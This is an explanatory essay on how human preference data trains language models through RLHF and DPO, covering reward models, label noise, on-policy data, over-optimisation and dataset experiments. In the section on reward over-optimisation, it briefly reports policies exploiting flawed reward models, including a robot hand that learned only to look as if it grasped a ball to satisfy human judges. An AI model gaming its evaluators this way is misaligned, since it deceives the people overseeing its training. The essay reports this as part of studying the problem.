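# Human preference data in RLHF and DPO, and the limits of collecting it by hand

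## How human preferences are used to train a language model

Human preference data records which of a language model's answers people prefer. Companies use it after a model's main training to make its answers more helpful, safer or better liked. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the answer the person preferred.

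In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two poems that leading models wrote in February 2025 when given the same request, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The first keeps a strict rhyme and ends with the ocean growing in the fish's heart. The second rhymes more loosely and jokes about the fish's "three seconds of memory". Lambert asks which is better and leaves the question open. Most readers will have an opinion in under a minute, but hardly any could write down the rule behind it.

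Training a model requires a number to increase, and the quality of a piece of writing is hard to reduce to one. A program could count rhymes, but a model trained on that count would learn little besides rhyming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with robots. An engineer who wants a robot to scramble an egg can write a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often score well on the formula and still scramble the egg badly. The paper's solution is to ask people only to recognise good behaviour, which they can often do even when they can neither define nor demonstrate it. Lambert similarly observes that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one.

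### From raw text to a labelled pair

Preference labels are used late in a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Lambert credits this stage with the model's knowledge of the world, its fluency and its broad capabilities. The pretrained model is very good at continuing text, but it is not yet an assistant and may well follow a question with more questions.

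In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the model trains to imitate them. For this stage of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that this training rewards closeness to the example text without distinguishing important departures, such as an invented fact, from minor ones, such as a different synonym. The model also learns to copy the weak examples along with the strong ones.

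In the next stage, the SFT model writes several answers to one prompt, and a labeller picks the best. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Those 36 pairs all come from one person looking at one prompt, so headline counts of preference pairs can overstate how much independent evidence was collected. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as though they were independent, a single pass over the data made the next model in the chain overfit, meaning that it learned the quirks of its training examples. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

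A preference label can record how much better one answer is, as well as which one is better. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint for a tie. Training then used only which answer won. Lambert also points out that the winning answer need not be good, only better than the other one, and that both may be wrong.

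Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. They do not claim that it captures human values in general.

### Turning choices into a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs to give any answer a score, so that a person doesn't have to score every answer the language model writes during training. Christiano and colleagues trained a model to stand in for the person because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch. Researchers usually build a reward model from a copy of the SFT model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

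The people supplied choices, however, and the reward model has to output scores. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the first goldfish poem a score of 1.5 and the second a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will pick the first poem. If the labeller picks the first, the training loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picks the second, the loss is −log(0.27), or about 1.31, and training pushes the scores together nearly three times as strongly. After tens of thousands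 of these updates, the reward model begins to predict which answers labellers will prefer, even among answers that nobody has labelled.

Only the difference between scores matters in this formula. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a score has no meaning on its own, and the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero by shifting all the scores so that their labellers' own example answers averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

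The formula also implies that labellers almost never make mistakes when the gap in quality is large, but a tired person can click the wrong button on an easy pair as readily as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the goldfish prediction from 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

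### Training the model on the score

Once the reward model is ready, researchers use it to train the language model further. They now call the language model the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes a complete answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the early work, then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The process repeats with the next prompt.

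This stage requires no human labeling. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 unlabeled prompts for it. The design saves human labor because people judge a limited set of comparisons once, and the reward model then scores as many new answers as the computers can generate.

It is also where things can go wrong. The reward model has learned from a certain kind of answer, and its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different. A policy left to chase the score freely may drift into exactly that territory. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, and the quantity that training maximises becomes

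score − β × (distance from the SFT model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets how large the penalty is for a given distance. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Developers can then collect new comparisons of answers from the improved policy, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

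DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a change of variables to derive each answer's score from the policy's own probabilities. The more probable an answer is under the policy than under the SFT model, the higher its implied score. Training puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the human labels. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest adjustments for pairs whose implied scores are in the wrong order.

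The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as a more direct use of the same data than RLHF. In RLHF, the preference pairs train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy, while in DPO the pairs train the policy directly. RLHF also uses new answers generated by the policy throughout training, whereas DPO in its basic form uses only a fixed batch of pairs. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO's most important effect was to make this kind of training easier to try. DPO simplified the engineering, but someone still has to supply the pairs, though Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would often like to reuse a public set.

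### Other sources of pairs and scores

Preference data may be less useful for training a model if a different model wrote the answers. Preference pairs are called on-policy when their answers came from the model being trained or a closely related one. Models differ in phrasing and typical mistakes, so a label on another model's answers may correct faults that this one doesn't have. Lambert considers on-policy data important for good results, but concedes that there is little public documentation of the need for it. If he is right, preference data becomes outdated as models change, in a way that well-written example answers do not.

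A language model can also supply the preference labels or scores, which are then called AI feedback. A model prompted to compare or score answers is called an LLM judge. It usually follows instructions that people wrote, so human judgement goes into the instructions once, whereas hand labelling requires it for every pair.

Some tasks can be scored without human judgment. A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from a check, such as running a program against its unit tests or comparing a sum with the known answer. In Lambert's version of the goldfish request, each sentence of the poem must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check this rule, and can even build preference pairs automatically by pairing a poem that follows it with one that doesn't, but readers still have to judge whether the poem is good.

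A rubric is a written list of criteria, often drawn up by an expert, that a judge uses to score an answer. A rubric for contract summaries might include whether the summary gives the termination date and whether it flags any unusual liability clause. The judge, human or machine, needs more judgement to apply these criteria than to run a check, but each criterion is narrower than the open question of taste, "which is better?" One rubric can also be used to score many answers.

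In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They asked people to compare video clips a second or two long, fitted a reward model to those comparisons, and trained the agents against it. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Rafailov and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published DPO in 2023.

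### Two claims about preference data

Two claims about human preference data need testing. The first is that it drives the alignment and capability gains of the leading AI laboratories, where alignment means roughly that a model does what people intend. The second is that collecting it by hand does not scale to companies that fine-tune models for their own tasks, rules or style.

Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* opens by calling preference data "the engine" of RLHF, and it names the cost and complexity of collection as one of the two main challenges. RLHF uses preference data by definition, so the remark about the engine doesn't show how much of a laboratory's progress comes from RLHF.

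The claim that preference data drives improvement in language models could mean three things. It could mean that a model would not improve at all without preference data. Researchers can test this by leaving the data out, or replacing it with AI feedback, and checking whether the model still improves. It could also mean that preference data is the largest source of improvement, ahead of better pretraining, more SFT or training on verifiable rewards. Comparing one model before and after RLHF can't establish this, because the comparison doesn't measure what the other ingredients contributed. Or it could mean that preference data is the scarce input that determines which laboratories pull ahead, because those with more or better labels have something their rivals can't get. Evidence for this would have to come from what laboratories buy and what their competitors achieve without it.

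These are easy to confuse. Training any language model requires electricity, but electricity gives neither of two laboratories an advantage if both can buy as much as they want.

The word "scale" in the second claim is also ambiguous. It might refer to money, since each new label costs about as much as the last. For a company, though, the tighter limit may be finding people to do the labeling. Judging an answer about the company's own contracts or code can take a domain expert, such as its lawyer or engineer, who already has other work. And if preference pairs do become outdated, that expert may have to label new pairs whenever the company switches to a new model.

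Hand labelling scales badly, and how much this matters depends on whether anything can replace human labels. If nothing can, a company that can't recruit, instruct and check its own labellers has to accept the preferences of its model supplier's labellers. If AI feedback, a rubric or a unit test works nearly as well, the company can skip most of the hand labelling, and the scaling problem matters much less.

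## What the theory says a human comparison is worth

The formulas behind RLHF and DPO give a rough value for a single human comparison. They show how much one label changes a model, how many extra labels are needed to make up for carelessly chosen ones, and when more training on the same labels makes the model worse.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

For a prompt x, RLHF searches for the policy π whose answers y have the highest average value of

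r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / SFT(y|x) )

This is the penalised score from before with the KL penalty written out. The policy gives answer y probability π(y|x), and the SFT model gives it probability SFT(y|x). If an answer is ten times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, the penalty subtracts 2.3β from its reward.

If the policy is free to take any probabilities at all, the best one has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues took over from earlier work:

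π*(y|x) = SFT(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert goes through the proof line by line in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The main step is to divide the objective by −β and combine the terms into one logarithm. This leaves the KL divergence between π and π*, plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

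When β is small, the score almost completely determines which outputs the best policy favors. For example, the two goldfish poems have scores of 1.5 and 0.5. If the SFT model writes them equally often, the best policy writes the first 2.7 times as often as the second with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

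r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / SFT(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Call log( π(y|x) / SFT(y|x) ) the answer's log-ratio. The DPO loss for one pair is then

−log sigmoid( β × (log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer) )

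A computer can calculate both log-ratios from the two models, but a judge, human or machine, still has to choose the preferred answer. Switching from RLHF to DPO therefore doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### One update, with the right label and the wrong one

Suppose that partway through training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, meaning that the policy is about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the SFT model was. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 0.37 times as likely as before. With β = 0.1, the numbers are:

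- margin: 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3
- predicted chance that the judge picks the preferred answer: sigmoid(0.3) ≈ 0.574
- loss: −log(0.574) ≈ 0.554
- gradient weight: sigmoid(−0.3) ≈ 0.43

In DPO, the gradient weight determines how strongly each human comparison affects the policy update. It equals the probability, under the current policy, that the human would prefer the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

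If the labeller clicked the wrong button, the margin becomes −0.3, the loss rises to about 0.854 and the weight to about 0.57. The wrong label gets about 35% more weight than the right one would have. The ratio between the two weights is exp(margin), so it grows as training succeeds. At a margin of 3, a wrong label gets about 20 times the weight of a right one.

Wrong labels do limited damage because right ones usually outnumber them. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random across many similar pairs, each with a clear best answer, the opposing pulls of right and wrong labels balance at a margin of about 1.1. At that margin, the policy predicts a 75% chance that the better answer is preferred. Random mistakes leave the policy less confident than it should be, but it still favors the better answer.

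### What random errors cost

Those mistakes increase the number of labels needed. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, but a quarter of all labels, chosen at random, are flipped. A then wins only 55% of the recorded votes. Its margin above an even split has halved, from ten points to five, while the random error in its vote share has hardly changed. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting the smaller margin with the same confidence takes four times as many votes.

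When the choice is close to even, a label with flip rate e carries (1 − 2e)² as much information about the margin as a clean one. A flip rate of 10% therefore means collecting about 1.6 times as many labels, 25% means four times as many, and 40% means 25 times as many. The increase is larger for lopsided pairs. If careful judges would split 90 to 10, a flip rate of 25% multiplies the labels needed to measure the margin by about nine, because the size of a large gap is estimated from how rarely the worse answer wins, and random errors can outnumber those rare wins.

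Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor in a different way. They bound the gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best possible one, and the bound is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e) and to one over the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the bound the same at e = 0.25 again takes four times as much data as with clean labels. The guarantee applies to a corrected version of DPO, which adjusts the gradient weight for the flip rate. In the worked example, the corrected weight would be about 0.93 for a right label and 1.07 for a wrong one. Three right labels to one wrong then give an average pull of 0.43 in the right direction, the same as with clean labels. The method needs more labels because the individual pulls are larger and partly cancel.

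The correction depends on knowing the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume the rate is known in their proof and suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice. They also assume that flips are independent, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the SFT model's answers cover the relevant range.

A team with a fixed budget has to decide whether to collect three votes on one pair or one vote on each of three pairs. Suppose each voter is wrong 25% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then wrong about 16% of the time, so its label is worth 0.47 of a clean one. Keeping the vote count, so that a unanimous verdict counts for more than a split one, raises this to about 0.52. Single votes on three different pairs are worth 0.25 each, or 0.75 together. Under these assumptions, the single votes are worth more at any error rate.

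But the result depends on assuming that all three pairs are close calls, are equally useful to the model and cost the same to produce, and that every voter is equally reliable. Repeat votes can also show which pairs people disagree about and which labellers are careless, which single votes can't. They make more sense for a test set, where each verdict has to be right. The calculation also doesn't address which pairs to label, a choice that could matter more than the number of votes.

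### Getting more out of the same labels

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO reach the same result when they pursue the same objective with the same labels, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules. They also argue from information theory that a reward model can only lose information that was in the labels, and that sampling new answers from the policy creates no new human preferences.

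The theory failed when tested on models trained to summarise posts. Every run started from the same SFT model and used the same human labels. One version used ordinary DPO. The other trained a reward model, had the policy write 25 summaries for each prompt, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as judge, the second version won clearly, even though both used the same optimiser and settings. A round of this training also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, with no further human input.

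Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A fixed number of labels may be enough to train a decent reward model, which judges summaries, but too few to directly train a good policy, which writes them. Reinforcement learning would then find a policy whose summaries the reward model scores highly. They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as full-sized ones, which supports this explanation. They present it only as the hypothesis that best survived their tests, and that level of confidence seems right. Even so, it seems fairly clear that a better algorithm can get more out of a set of human labels but still needs one to start from. Lambert goes further and rates the choice among DPO-style algorithms as far less important than the starting model and the data.

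### Why a model learns less from another model's answers

A comparison is evidence about the two answers in it. Suppose a model always rhymes its poems, and every labelled pair has one rhyming poem and one unrhymed poem. Labellers prefer the rhyming poems, but the model already rhymes, and the labels don't show which of its own poems readers would like best.

DPO has a further weakness with such data. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the two labelled answers and constrains nothing else. In the worked example, lowering both log-ratios by 5, to −3 and −6, leaves the margin at 0.3 and the loss at 0.554. But the policy is now 20 times less likely than the SFT model to write the preferred answer, and the lost probability has gone to unlabelled answers.

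*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the labelled answers cover everything that any policy might write. RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the SFT model, because it measures the KL penalty on new answers from the policy being trained, and the penalty rises if that policy moves far from the SFT model. Part of the remedy needs no extra labelling. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled answers to DPO, and the hybrid beat plain DPO at summarisation.

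*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces much of the missing probability to rejected answers that the model would hardly ever have written. Making those answers even less likely moves probability onto whatever the model was already most confident about. The effect is weaker when the rejected answers came from the model itself, because they are less unlikely to begin with. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same effect in a simple statistical classifier, which suggests that it has little to do with language itself. A fall in the probability of both labelled answers isn't always bad. Song and colleagues point out that if both are mediocre, a model that generalises well should move away from them and towards something better.

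The strongest theoretical case for on-policy data comes from *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026). It uses a coverage number, C, which is large when the labelled answers poorly represent what the ideal policy would write. Learning from a fixed batch takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons to bring the error down to ε. If the policy writes a new batch of answers after each update and a judge labels them, the number of comparisons that depends on C falls to about C × log(1/ε). With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that number falls from 100,000 to about 2,300. On-policy learning also needs a separate number of comparisons that grows as 1/ε² but doesn't depend on C.

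Collecting comparisons in successive batches takes fewer of them than using one fixed batch, because the first batch improves the policy a little, the improved policy writes answers closer to the ideal, and labels on those answers are more informative. Both approaches still need roughly C comparisons to get started. If a different model wrote the answers in the fixed batch, the formula uses that model's coverage, which could be much worse.

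Kim and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy and a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. On-policy DPO also did better in their experiments on language models. Earlier experiments had mixed results. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that on-policy reinforcement learning mattered a good deal in some cases, while a fixed batch was enough in others.

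By this result, a company labelling by hand needs fewer comparisons in total if it labels on-policy, but it has to collect them in rounds, with people available each time the model changes. Kim and colleagues say DPO data is usually a fixed batch because human feedback is expensive and slow, whereas an LLM judge can provide labels immediately.

### Training too hard on a reward model

More optimisation against a fixed set of labels eventually makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs, and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results against the gold reward.

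The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing D for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n sampling: gold reward = D × (a − bD)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = D × (a − b log D)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at D = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at D = a/b.

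Gao and colleagues separate two causes of the fall. The first is random error in the reward model's scores. Some answers rank highest partly because random error raised their scores, so the real gain is smaller than the gain in score. Under ordinary assumptions about the noise, this alone never turns a gain into a loss. The fall comes mostly from the second cause, the drift toward answers unlike those in the labelled data, which the KL penalty is meant to limit. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after answers have become too long for readers.

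Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many labels improved the gold reward substantially, whereas going over the same labels four times didn't improve it at all. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Fresh labels on the improved policy's answers should help more. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of b × D × log k from splitting the same distance D into k rounds of labelling, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

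DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the gain achievable with M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Extra labels add little because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws rises. A team therefore risks over-optimisation if it allows a larger K than log M can support, and wastes labels if it allows a smaller one.

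They tested the predicted effect of M, the number of comparisons, by varying it from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Over that 500-fold range, the square root of log M rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern held when simulated Bradley–Terry noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, although a plain logarithm then fitted about as well. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts.

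If this pattern carries over to people, random errors do less damage than the earlier calculation implies. A 25% flip rate might reduce 300,000 labels to the equivalent of 75,000, but that lowers the square root of log M by only about 6%. Aouad and colleagues say that human preferences and actual policy training still need to be tested.

### Errors that more labels don't fix

All of these results assume that the labels reflect a single true score for each answer. Labels pooled from several people may not. If one labeller ranks three poems A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Song and colleagues say that their model rules such cases out. Swamy and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry assumption unreasonable for labels pooled across raters, but use it for most of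 their paper, as nearly everyone does.

Shared bias is a bigger problem, because none of the tests above detects it. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.3 points, but every labeller unconsciously adds 0.5 points for length. Each labeller then picks the better answer only 45% of the time. A majority of three picks it 43% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 16%. Extra votes reduce the damage from random flips, but here they make the majority more likely to be wrong. A reward model trained on these labels could fit them perfectly, because quality plus a bonus for length is a valid Bradley–Terry score.

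The over-optimisation experiments can't detect this either, because their gold reward is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball, because the people watching labelled what they saw. On-policy labelling wouldn't have helped, because the policy converges on the preferences of whoever is judging, as Kim and colleagues note.

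## Experiments on how much preference data improves a model

In the earliest experiments on RLHF for language models, people compared answers from tuned and untuned models and preferred the tuned models' answers by wide margins. Later experiments changed one factor at a time and also scored the models on benchmarks. Preference training has fairly reliably produced answers that judges like better, but its effect on mathematics, code and knowledge has varied between models.

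### The founding results

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers read Reddit posts and choose the better of two summaries, one written by a model and one by the poster. After training on human comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) won 61% of the time, while an SFT model ten times its size won 43%. The full dataset held 64,832 comparisons.

Some of the RLHF models' advantage came from having learned to write longer summaries. Length explained roughly a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's lead over SFT. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred that model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

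Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, five more points of accuracy would take about 23 times as many comparisons. When the researchers optimised policies too hard against one reward model, labellers liked the summaries less and less, so over-optimisation happens with real human judges as well as simulated ones.

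Collecting the labels took thousands of hours, so Stiennon and colleagues could not also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries for SFT. Their results show that comparisons helped, but without that baseline they don't show that comparing summaries was a better use of the labellers' time than writing them.

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. That result reflects the effect of SFT as well as preference data. Comparing the largest InstructGPT model with an SFT model of the same size gives a better measure of the preference stage. Labellers preferred the InstructGPT model about 73% of the time, and they preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

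Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of its 40 or so contractors. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text. But RLHF lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some pretraining into the RLHF stage.

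### Data against algorithm

These studies each tested a whole procedure, so they couldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the data and the algorithm separately. They used DPO to train a separate copy of the SFT version of Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on each of 14 public preference datasets. They scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks covering six kinds of skill.

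The SFT model averaged 56.8. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, raised this to 61.0. The worst, a set of votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, lowered it to 51.5, a difference of 9.5 points between the two datasets. Ivison and colleagues then compared PPO with DPO on five of the datasets, using identical labels, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one added 0.6 points. They ranked data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and the choice of unlabelled prompts for PPO.

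Much of the 9.5-point range comes from safety. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, perhaps because the site's volunteers preferred more toxic answers. Without safety in the average, the range shrinks to 5.5 points and PPO's advantage to about 0.3, so the ranking stays the same.

But the 14 datasets differ in their prompts, answers, size and labellers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. One comparison comes close. UltraFeedback has an overall score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as honesty. Choosing the preferred answers by the average of the separate scores gave 61.0, while using the overall score gave 60.3. The 0.7 difference is no larger than the average gap between PPO and DPO. The experiments strongly support choosing a good dataset before worrying about the algorithm, but they are much weaker evidence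 that better labels on the same answers would matter as much.

Later work gives more weight to how the training is run. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. In early tests, models trained on UltraFeedback with a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on settings such as β and the number of passes over the data. The model had scored 55.7 before this training, so poor settings could make it worse even with good data. Training on 14 different mixtures of preference data gave a narrower range of averages, from 60.5 to 62.3, but these mixtures overlapped heavily and so differed less than Ivison and colleagues' 14 datasets.

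Training settings can change which data looks better. At one learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, the mixture that Lambert and colleagues chose for their 70-billion-parameter model scored 71.1, while another mixture scored 72.7. At a lower rate, the chosen mixture scored 74.4 and the other 71.2, so a team that had tested only the higher rate would probably have kept the worse mixture.

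The reward model may also matter more than its low ranking suggests. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best style-corrected scores on Arena Hard, which uses an LLM to judge responses to difficult user requests. The smaller ones noticeably lowered scores on Arena Hard, mathematics and code. Noise in the reward may matter more when the model being trained already has strong skills that it could lose.

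### More pairs or better pairs

More preference data helps mainly when it adds new information. Lambert and colleagues found that scores rose as they added preference pairs with new prompts, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by making more pairs out of the same answers gave no overall improvement. Pairs that reuse the same answers provide less evidence than an equal number of independent pairs, as with the 36 pairs that Ouyang and colleagues drew from a single ranking.

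Adding new prompts doesn't always improve a model. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the share of newly collected training prompts used in RLHF rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes this to a scarcity of good prompts. The prompts were for the policy to answer and involved no new human labels, so the result concerns the reinforcement learning stage more than the labelling.

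Filtering the pairs can help too. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), models trained on the half of a dataset with the best answers consistently beat models trained on a random half.

Researchers disagree about what makes a preference pair good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an experiment that held one answer in each pair fixed and varied the quality of the other. Improving the preferred answers raised results on every benchmark, while changing the quality of the rejected answers had no consistent effect. This suggests that a company should spend its money on excellent preferred answers.

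*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that the contrast between the two answers in a pair matters more than how good either one is. In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was trained on pairs written by two much smaller models, with the 3-billion-parameter model's answer always marked as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. When the test was repeated on an OLMo 2 model, training on these pairs worked as well as training on the original preference data, which had required far stronger models to produce.

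*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on the next generation of these open models, tests this idea particularly clearly. The team generated preferred answers with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected answers with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 after further SFT on the preferred answers alone, but rose to 72.9 after DPO on pairs that matched each of those answers with a worse one.

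The two findings could both hold. Better preferred answers may help where they are available, and a model may still learn from a clear contrast where they aren't. But the contrast has to be in quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports consistently low performance when a single pair of models wrote all the answers. The model being trained can then learn to tell the two apart by superficial features of their answers, and the study used a wider range of models to make that harder.

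### What carefully checked human labels added

UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 pairs all took their labels from models or a fixed rule. The most useful recent experiments on the effect of human labels come from NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs with labels from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The labelling company Scale AI supplied labellers for general, scientific and coding questions, and the translation company Translated supplied them for 13 languages other than English. Labellers of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and labellers of code needed software engineering experience.

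Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". They wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice and could search the internet, but couldn't use language models. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those were more than two steps apart. Agreement on the remaining pairs was very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), partly because the filtering had removed the worst disagreements.

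Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. The best scores were 82.4% and 73.7%, compared with 70.1% and 64.3% for the best reward models in the papers that introduced those benchmarks. Roughly half of the improvement came from the new labels. When they trained the same starting model on HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier NVIDIA dataset of 9,125 human-labelled pairs, it scored 77.3% and 68.6%.

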